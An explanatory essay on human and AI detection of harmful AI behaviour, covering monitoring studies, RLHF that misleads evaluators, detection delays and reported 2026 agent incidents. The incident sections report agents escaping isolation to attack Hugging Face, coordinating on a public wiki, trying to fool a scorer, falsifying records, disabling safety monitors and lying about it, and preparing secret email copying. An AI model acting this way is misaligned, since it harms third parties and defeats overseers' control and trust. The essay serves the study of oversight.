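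One test question concerned a user who had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. People had to say which of two replies the user had preferred. One reply ended by asking about a movie the user had watched, and all three people without AI help correctly chose it. The AI called the movie question out of place or irrelevant, and all six people who received its help chose the other reply. They had not seen the earlier conversation, where the movie had presumably come up.

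These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that people were randomly assigned to get help, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 89.7% figure also depends on very few people, because only 11 answered the robot questions without help. Sonnet provided one kind of help and Gemini the other, so a difference between the two could come from either the method or the model.

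Small decisions in the analysis also affected the results. One collection had about seven answers per question in the group without help and about three in the others, because it included answers left over from earlier work. Votes that combine more answers are more accurate, and this alone reversed the apparent effect of the help until the researchers removed the extra answers.

### An earlier study with a wider gap

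Xu, Dahmani and colleagues ran a similar test a few months earlier in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), with more than 420 people, 1,886 questions and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Committees answered 49.9% of the test questions correctly, and the model answered 68.9% correctly. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, compared with 12.7% in the later study.

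Much of this difference probably comes from the questions. Xu and colleagues included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which people scored 12.5% and the model 19.3%. People who lack the subject knowledge can't correct a model's answers to such questions, however carefully they read. People corrected roughly 29% of the model's errors in the earlier study and 37% in the later one.

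The two studies found different effects when people got help from a model. Xu and colleagues gave help only on 191 questions where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on these questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Most of the gain came on questions where the model was right, with people's accuracy rising by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In the later study, people got worse where the model was wrong. That study gave help on every question, including those where the model was confidently wrong, and people may follow a model less blindly when it is visibly unsure. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and questions.

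Splitting questions into parts helped people with reading and fact-finding, but not on three datasets about deception. Xu and colleagues think the parts drew people's attention to what a conversation was about and away from whether the AI was acting deceptively. If they are right, an assistant can leave out what an observer should look for even when all its answers are correct.

Neither study found a good way to decide when to believe people over the model. Xu and colleagues tried rules based on how confident each side was, and the combination reached 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of confidence measures, models and questions, and on average the result was 0.3 points worse than using either the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Several of their methods missed about 59% of the useful human corrections in the three collections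 on danger and deception, but only 3 or 4% in the other five. On unsafe robot tasks, the model was sometimes wrong in all five attempts, so a rule based on consistency discarded the judgments of people who had noticed the danger.

### A hundred minutes with a transcript

The robot tasks are short, whereas an engineer who reviews an AI agent has to read a long log. SHADE-Arena (2025) is closer to that situation. Human annotators read transcripts of agents at work and rated how suspicious each one was. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports that they spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript and reached an AUC of 0.65, while the best AI monitor reached 0.87.

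AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

Suppose a reader gives three harmful transcripts the scores 80, 60 and 30, and three harmless ones 50, 20 and 10. The harmful transcript has the higher score in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs (the exception is 30 against 50), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Because AUC compares pairs, it doesn't depend on how rare harmful transcripts are or on the score at which someone raises an alarm.

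An AUC can still be converted into a hit rate if we assume that the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width. A reader with an AUC of 0.65 who flags 5% of harmless transcripts would then catch only about 14% of the harmful ones. At the same false alarm rate, the best monitor would catch about 48%. The engineer imagined at the start, who flagged 5% of harmless runs and 90% of dangerous ones, would need an AUC of about 0.98. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but these annotators were clearly far worse than she was at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

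*Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the annotators as people with a coding background who had reviewed AI-written text before. They had some basic training for the task but no extended practice in scoring transcripts consistently. Three annotators scored each transcript, and there are 153 human scores, so the result comes from about 51 transcripts. They reported their own times and received a flat fee meant to cover 120 minutes, which gave anyone who had hurried a reason to report a longer time.

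The two complementarity studies provide newer human results on transcripts from the same source, though as plain accuracy, which can't be compared directly with AUC:

| | Committee of people | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 61.0% | 68.9% and 71.7% |

The AI did better both times. The first row covers only 64 transcripts and the second about 106, so chance could account for several points in either figure. The two committees' scores also differ by 19 points, so neither figure is very reliable on its own. Committee scores overstate how well one person does alone. In the later study, a single person was right on 56.0% of the transcripts. None of the three studies recruited people for their experience in investigating break-ins, so we don't know how well such people would do.

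### When a model learns from people's approval

The outputs in these tests were fixed before people judged them. But companies also train models on people's judgements, and the outputs can then adapt to what people fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with models that are now very old. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will rate highly.

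On the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. On the programming task, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests of their own. People without a time limit had worked out the correct answers to the reading questions and written the full set of tests for the programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train the model on, so the researchers rewarded it for programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

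The models barely got better at either task, but people approved their wrong outputs much more often:

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, trained on ratings of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call these approvals false positives, but they are misses for an observer whose job is to flag bad outputs. Counted this way, the share of bad programs that observers caught fell from about 70% to 52%.

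People put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But a wrong program typically failed the first test somebody wrote for it before training, while afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five tests. The programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence. When it wrongly argued that a change in academic publishing would bring publishers more money, it invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

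Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They checked the study's code and found that the language model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. They estimate that about 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward answers for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both the language model and the reward model the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the effect they were looking for disappeared. The original team replied that limited information is a realistic part of the design.

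The objection is right that the study is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading outputs, since a company that wants correct answers wouldn't hide the passage from its own model. But Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on approval can reward misleading people. However the outputs came about, people who had the passage in front of them approved far more of the wrong ones. The study therefore still shows that outputs can become harder to catch without becoming any better, and that people miss more of the wrong ones even when they try just as hard.

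### Decisions that a model influenced

An AI's bad advice may do harm when a person follows it. In a Google DeepMind test called "decision_sabotage", models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56% of the time, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, April 2026). The test is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Phuong and colleagues published this safety case in 2025 to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do severe harm by scheming.

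The review quotes this figure from the developer's own test as a reason to doubt that human oversight works as well as the safety case assumes. Barrett and colleagues caution that the test measures persuasion and influence more than stealth, and that weak oversight or time pressure on the users could also explain its results.

A percentage like this also needs to be compared with the share of people who would make the bad choice without the model's influence. Suppose 45% of people make the bad choice after talking to a model that steers them towards it. The model swayed few of them if 40% would have made that choice anyway, but many if only 5% would have. The percentage also doesn't measure whether people detected the influence, because someone can notice that an assistant is pushing an option and still think the option is good. Until someone repeats the test with a comparison group, 35 to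 56% is a reason to take the risk seriously, but not a miss rate comparable to the others.

### Which of these errors come from opacity

People missed many bad outputs in these experiments, but none of the experiments tested whether the opacity of the models was the cause. Such a test would have to show that the same person, given the same output and the same time, would have judged it correctly if she had understood the model's representations. The experiments' designs do make it possible to separate some of the other causes.

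Much of the trouble people had with the reading task came from long passages and too little time. The passages are about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, but people had only three minutes. Those who supplied the right answers had no time limit, and they didn't need to understand any AI model to find them.

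On SHADE-Arena, the best AI monitor did much better than the people, although the AI monitors had the same instructions and transcripts. Neither group could look inside the agent, so its opacity doesn't easily explain the gap. Two simple explanations are that AI monitors don't lose concentration during long tasks and that they may know more about the software in the log. A more complicated one is a kind of concept mismatch, in which the monitor shares some concepts with the agent that people lack. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some annotators only the relevant part of each transcript, giving others the whole transcript in short sessions, and recruiting a third group who know the software well.

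People also judge outputs badly because they trust the assistant too much or too little. In the complementarity studies, they trusted the AI too much when it was wrong. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how well people detect deception with a model's advice. They couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad, so their results depended largely on which they got. With an accurate model they reached an AUC of 0.76, but the model alone reached 0.90, so they would have done better to follow it every time. With a poor model they reached 0.57, hardly better than guessing.

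Some results are evidence against opacity as a general explanation for why people miss bad outputs. People without help recognised nearly nine in ten of the detailed unsafe robot plans, and on short, fully specified tasks they caught dangers that two AI models had missed. They could do this without knowing how the model that wrote the plan represents a kitchen, because the danger was visible in the plan and the household.

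Deception differs from other bad outputs because a false message is deceptive only if the model had information that it was false, and that information may exist only inside the model. Opacity should therefore hinder detection most here. On Liar's Bench, committees answered only 46.9% of the test questions correctly, no better than a coin toss. This fits the opacity explanation but doesn't prove it, because Sonnet scored 46.6% and people may also have lacked the facts they needed to tell whether a message was false. If people who know those facts and have plenty of time still can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, the reason is probably that they don't know what information the model had.

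## Recognising danger in time

Annotators spent 103 minutes on each SHADE-Arena transcript, and they could take that long because the agent had already finished. A live agent keeps working while an engineer reads its log. If it sends out the customer database and she recognises the danger an hour later, she is too late to prevent the leak.

### Four dates

Suppose the agent logs in to the backup server at 2 a.m. and the log records this in the same second. The engineer reads the log at 9 a.m. and sees that something is wrong. Six weeks later, her company tells its customers. These are four separate dates: the act, the first visible trace, recognition by a responsible person, and public disclosure. A responsible person is someone who can stop the system or get it stopped. The detection delay runs from the act to recognition, here seven hours, and has two parts:

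$$\text{detection delay} = (t_{\text{trace}} - t_{\text{act}}) + (t_{\text{recognition}} - t_{\text{trace}})$$

Better logging shortens the first part of the delay, and more or better reading shortens the second. The first part can be negative, because preparations often leave traces before the harmful act. For example, the engineer's agent found the password at line 212 and used it at line 213. If she recognises the preparations early enough, the whole delay is negative, so she can stop the agent before it does harm.

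Disclosure happens after detection, so it doesn't affect the detection delay, but it matters to people outside the company. If an agent has stolen another firm's passwords, that firm won't know to change them until somebody tells it or it discovers the theft itself.

### How long an observer can afford to wait

The tolerable delay depends on how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it. Let *H* be the most harm a company would accept, and let *a* be the time it needs to stop an agent once someone has recognised the danger. If harm grows by a constant amount *r* per hour, the longest tolerable delay is *H*/*r* − *a*. If it starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* hours, the longest tolerable delay is

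$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h_0}\right) - a$$

An agent that wastes $100 of computing time an hour takes 100 hours to waste $10,000, so checking it every three days is enough to keep the loss below that. Another agent might spread a faulty setting from one server to others, with the number of faulty servers doubling every hour. A company that can repair 64 servers overnight then has six hours to notice the problem and stop the agent. Hiring enough people to repair 128 gives it only one more hour.

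Some harm cannot be stopped or reversed once the AI has acted. Nobody can recall an email full of card numbers, so the company has to block such emails or have a person approve outgoing emails before they are sent. The approver then has to spot the rare bad email among thousands of good ones.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and its reviewers flag 80% of the dangerous actions and 20% of the safe ones.

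| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 19,980 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 79,920 |

Only about 0.4% of the alarms are real, and checking the false ones delays confirmation of the real ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, ten people need about 21 working days to check all 20,060. If they check the alarms in random order, a real one waits about two weeks on average before anyone confirms it.

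The reviewers could shorten the queue by flagging only the most suspicious actions. Assume again that the suspicion scores of dangerous and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width. If equally skilled reviewers flag only 1% of harmless actions, the share of dangerous actions they catch falls to about 26%. Ten people can check the remaining 1,025 alarms in little more than a day, but 74 of the 100 dangerous actions raise no alarm.

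In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. A screener who has seen a thousand harmless bags may, without deciding to, give up sooner on the next one or want more evidence before she calls something a weapon. She will be right more often if she raises fewer alarms, so this isn't necessarily carelessness. But it becomes a serious problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

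Automation complacency is the related tendency to check a machine less closely when it usually works, especially when there is other work to do. Improving an agent can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching dangerous actions. If a new version reduces dangerous actions from 100 to 50, but reviewers catch only 60% of them instead of 80%, they miss 20, as many as before.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to do her own work while judging each step the agent proposes, and after many requests for approval she stops checking them closely. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them. Programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.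 Over time they lose practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Their argument draws heavily on other kinds of automation, on chatbots and on programmers' accounts of their own work. It makes a convincing case that people who supervise agents get worse at it, but doesn't establish how fast. They recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important points, and rotating reviewers before they tire. A company could also plant fake dangers in the logs, so that reviewers meet dangers more often and the company can find out how many they miss.

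Other AI models now do much of the monitoring. They don't get bored, but they do miss problems and raise false alarms. OpenAI explains in its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, that its monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions.

Counts of flags are therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its model GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the illustration above, halving the dangerous actions would only reduce the flags from 20,060 to 20,030. A drop in dangerous actions can halve the flags on its own only if at least half of the original flags were for dangerous actions, which may be true of OpenAI's more severe ones. If the share was smaller, Astra's harmless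 actions must also look less suspicious. Either way, some flags may have disappeared because Astra's dangerous actions are harder to spot. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

### Dates from 2026

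Since July 2026, companies and outside investigators have published enough dates to compare some real delays. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the timeline that outside researchers reconstructed for a German wiki. The dates for the last three cases come from Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* and Cornelißen (2026), *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery date for the exposed key. A dash marks a date that these sources don't give.

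| Incident | Act | First known trace | Recognition by the developer | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Forerunners from May 8; staff saw some around May 26 | Alert on July 19, connection made on July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents use a German wiki as a message board | May 24 – July 2 | Public from May 24; a moderator noticed on June 2 | – | September 4 |
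| Anthropic's models attack real organisations during tests | From April | – | – | July 30 (first three cases) |
| An OpenAI model uses an exposed key without permission | – | – | May 25 | Mid-September |
| An OpenAI agent suppresses safety alerts | October 3 | – | By October 20 | October 20 |
| An OpenAI agent removes a safety monitor | October 6 | – | By October 20 | October 20 |
| An OpenAI agent prepares to copy email secretly | October 17 | – | By November 18 | November 18 |

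### Whether nobody looked or nobody understood

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The attack had ended six days before the alert of July 19, so even an immediate reaction couldn't have stopped it. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, not the attack. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, when the two companies compared the credentials they had found.

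The agents' own words are strong evidence that people could have understood what they were doing, so this is not a clear case of opacity causing harm. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI found that the models also reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the evaluation. When OpenAI later ran its existing review system for products on a sample of the records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it had not been running during the tests. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that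 nobody was looking during the days of the attack.

In the weeks before, however, people did look at what the agents were doing. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced the activity to a cyberattack test in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Another alert came on July 5, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store. This time the responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store, so they shut it down and made repairs. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

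On June 27, two weeks before the attack, someone looked at a trace of the agents' behaviour, which left plenty of time to act. The staff could describe what the agents were doing, but they misjudged how dangerous it was and let them go on. The repairs of early July suggest that the staff saw mainly a security hole to close, when the greater danger was a group of agents that would look for the next one. OpenAI writes that the importance of the agents' communication was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incidents.

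A better understanding of the models' internals might have changed that decision by showing how persistently they would pursue a way to cheat. But their behaviour had been showing this since May, and someone who put the separate observations together could have seen it without looking inside a network.

The records were hard to read in some respects. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The attacking agents had also developed jargon, such as calling an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer in a way that they believed would disqualify it. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified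 parts of the record, though only on a small scale. These problems make it harder to reconstruct who did what, but a reader could see that the agents were breaking into another company without knowing what "PHASEONE" meant.

The two investigations also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This disagreement matters for preventing a similar attack, but neither side needed to settle it to recognise the attack as dangerous.

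This evidence has an important gap because the account of OpenAI's decisions on June 27 and July 5 comes from OpenAI itself. The outside investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was beyond their remit. OpenAI does concede that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, even though this reflects badly on it.

Within a few hours of the first message on July 8, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages, so a weekly review would have come too late. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if the problem remains unresolved. That is fast enough to matter in a case like this one, but it wouldn't necessarily have helped on June 27. Staff had investigated that alert and decided that the test could continue, and the automatic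 pause doesn't take effect if staff wrongly consider a problem resolved.

### A public message board that looked like spam

Another group of OpenAI's agents posted messages where anyone could read them. Nolan reports that they made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers, where they exchanged tips on cheating and hiding their behaviour. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

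A moderator noticed the pages on June 2 and began removing them as spam. The moderator didn't need to know anything about AI to see that they didn't belong there. But deleting pages didn't stop the agents, which began making backup copies. The moderator had the evidence but no authority over the agents, and only OpenAI could switch them off.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. The agents' activity stopped on June 22, apart from a final burst on July 1 and 2. The outside researchers noticed that visitors connected with OpenAI had come to the site shortly before the activity stopped, and inferred that its staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, some people at OpenAI knew that agents were organising on an improvised message board five days before the staff on call let the cyberattack test continue. Nothing published shows that the two groups knew of each other's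 discoveries, so each may have recognised part of the danger without anyone at the company recognising the whole.

The agents began posting on the wiki 103 days before the public learned about it on September 4. According to Reuters, the researchers found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters later reported at least ten more affected sites. The man who hosts six of the affected wikis said OpenAI had not contacted him.

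### Tests against real targets

Anthropic's cases show that an observer who is mistaken about a model's surroundings can misread its log. Hindustan Times describes four cybersecurity tests in which the company mistakenly left its models connected to the internet. One model was given a fictional target with a name similar to that of a real business. It reached the real business, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another model published a malicious software package that real systems then installed. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the earliest of the first three cases dated from April, so at least three months passed before the public heard of it.

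The testers had asked for attacks, so a log entry recording stolen user data would indicate success if the victim was fictional but a crime if the victim was real. Someone who believed that the test was disconnected could read every line attentively and see nothing wrong. If that is what happened, the third condition, correct reading, failed, but explaining the model's representations would not have corrected the mistake. The testers were missing a fact about a network connection, which they could have checked without looking at the model.

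### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The two cases from early October are more difficult because the agents interfered with the evidence that people rely on. Both agents were doing ordinary programming work for OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that each considered whether to keep a safety monitor, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

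In the October 3 case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. The trace existed, but no one looked at it, so the second condition failed. In the October 6 case, the agent removed the monitor from the software it was changing, so future misbehaviour there might leave no trace. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent wrongly said it hadn't. The user had asked the right question, but comparing the old and new code would have provided better evidence than the agent's word.

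Neither run stopped automatically, and OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only rating that immediately pages its security team. OpenAI published both cases on October 20, so it took at most 17 days to recognise one and 14 days to recognise the other.

OpenAI identified the behaviour from the agents' actions and written reasoning, but concedes that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation". The models may not understand why monitoring is important, or they may have a tendency to evade it. OpenAI plans to separate these possibilities by giving agents matched pairs of tasks, repeatedly letting them continue from the same point, and examining their internal activity. It has also instructed its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. This precaution is sensible on either explanation, but it covers only evasion that the reviewer can spot, and if the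 models do tend to evade monitoring, their next attempt may look different.

The case OpenAI published on November 18 went better. Cornelißen describes an agent that was supposed to write a document about health and fitness during a training run. After replacing its long working history with an accurate summary, it started preparing scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the scripts, and they never ran. They were evidence of danger that the monitoring could detect before the harmful act. It is less clear whether the monitoring prevented the harm or the agent would never have run the scripts anyway.

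Here too, OpenAI recognised the danger without being sure of the cause. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying it suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for a model to read. A person can recognise that a script that secretly copies email is dangerous without knowing whether this explanation is right.

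### Clocks that start too late

OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of recognising it. It discovered on May 25 that a model had used an exposed key without permission, but didn't publish that case until nearly four months later, in a group of six reports.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists six business days for cases that are ready to publish, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and more time for complex ones. The company has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people,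 property or the environment. These reports go to the authorities, not the public.

The European deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. A developer that takes three months to notice an attack and four days to report it has met the deadline, though the damage was done during those three months. Such a rule may also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they don't have to report what they haven't found. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which four unnamed people describe resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers, to widening the investigation of its agents. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation of the wiki incident. Whichever account is right, a disclosure deadline also needs a rule about how often companies must look for incidents.

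### Incidents still waiting for someone to notice

OpenAI has been searching its old records since the summer. In September it disclosed that agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, and said it had found no sign that they had broken into the SEC's systems. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) also reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

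The search is far from complete. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has notified more than a hundred organisations and expects to need months to review about 50 petabytes of data. If it were all plain text, one person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 60 million years to read it. Much of it surely isn't prose, but people will still see only the small part that a program selects.

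Real delays are probably longer than those in the table, because a list compiled in November 2026 can include only incidents that someone had recognised by then. Suppose agents did 100 dangerous things in June, and people notice half of them within a month and the other half after a year. The November list would contain 50 incidents, none with a delay of more than a month.

Counts of reported incidents have a similar weakness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days up to August 7, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. Agents may have misbehaved more often, or more people may have been looking for incidents since the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers who found the German wiki could search for it because its pages were public, but they could not search an AI company's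 servers.

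## What expert opinion can add

People who can't search an AI company's servers have to rely on those who know more about its systems. But an expert in one subject can miss a danger that an expert in another would see at once. The staff on call at OpenAI on June 27 understood AI agents far better than most people do, yet they let the cyberattack test continue.

### Builders, domain experts and forecasters

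People who build models know what training tends to produce, so they may notice that an agent passed a test by editing the test, where a layperson would see only that it passed. But they may know much less about the field where the harm would occur. If an agent changes a hospital's drug database, a pharmacist who doesn't know what a neural network is can recognise that one entry now permits a fatal dose.

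Knowledge of past accidents can also correct developers' assumptions. Google DeepMind argued in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that a model with unintended aims would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no concealment. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm of $1 billion or 100 deaths, but they put the CrowdStrike losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The CrowdStrike case is therefore enough to support their point that a single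 change that passes ordinary checks can do severe harm.

Forecasters specialise in estimating how likely events are. A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance happen. She can often tell that a prediction is overconfident, or that a striking incident is weak evidence of how common such incidents are, but forecasting skill does not teach her to read an AI system's logs.

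Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do is a different skill from recognising that one is doing something dangerous. An analyst who correctly forecast in 2024 that agents would be breaking into companies by mid-2026 may be unable to find the one break-in among 10,000 nightly runs. A security investigator might find it in minutes, even if he hadn't expected such break-ins before 2035.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

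The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- the judgement of people who assess experts, including formal credentials
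- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

All of these assess the experts, because a novice has little hope of settling the question herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that trying to do so is "extremely unpromising".

A novice can't judge the truth of most claims in an expert's argument. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from watching two experts debate. If one has a rebuttal for every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth answers may show only practice at debating.

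This test fails when a novice listens to a dispute about AI in which both sides can answer every objection. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI systems might take over AI research. Participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off earlier. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that each group could explain away evidence against its view. When sceptics of fast progress pointed out that models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the other group could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When that group pointed out that AI was taking over more and more tasks, the sceptics could reply that these were the easy ones.

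Credentials are not much better evidence. A distinguished career in building models shows that someone can build them, but it is weaker evidence that they can forecast, and weaker still that they can recognise a break-in or a fatal dose. Goldman also points out that credentials are partly a form of agreement, because those who award them require mastery of the methods and facts they themselves consider fundamental. If a whole field shares a mistaken assumption, its professors will teach it to the students they certify.

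### Who sees the most and who can speak freely

Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to find out. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies sponsor research on drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a favourable report sponsored by a drug company is weak evidence, and an unfavourable one deserves extra attention because the company had no reason to want it.

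Staff at AI companies resemble the sponsored researchers, except that they also see things nobody else can. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected the companies to release them. If the larger group is right, outside critics will often be judging weaker systems than the ones companies use internally.

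The more sceptical interviewees said that companies depend on investors, so they gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. But academics face pressures too. One interviewee said that anyone who raises the more dramatic scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described criticism as a way of showing that you know enough. Company researchers said that firm believers tend to leave universities for AI companies. Some of the difference in opinion therefore existed before either group saw its evidence.

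A company can gain by overstating its models' abilities and by understating their dangers, so a novice should ask whether the company benefits if people believe the particular claim. OpenAI has admitted that early signals could have led it to act sooner against its agents. That admission goes against its interest, so she can give it more weight than an assurance from the company that its next model is safe.

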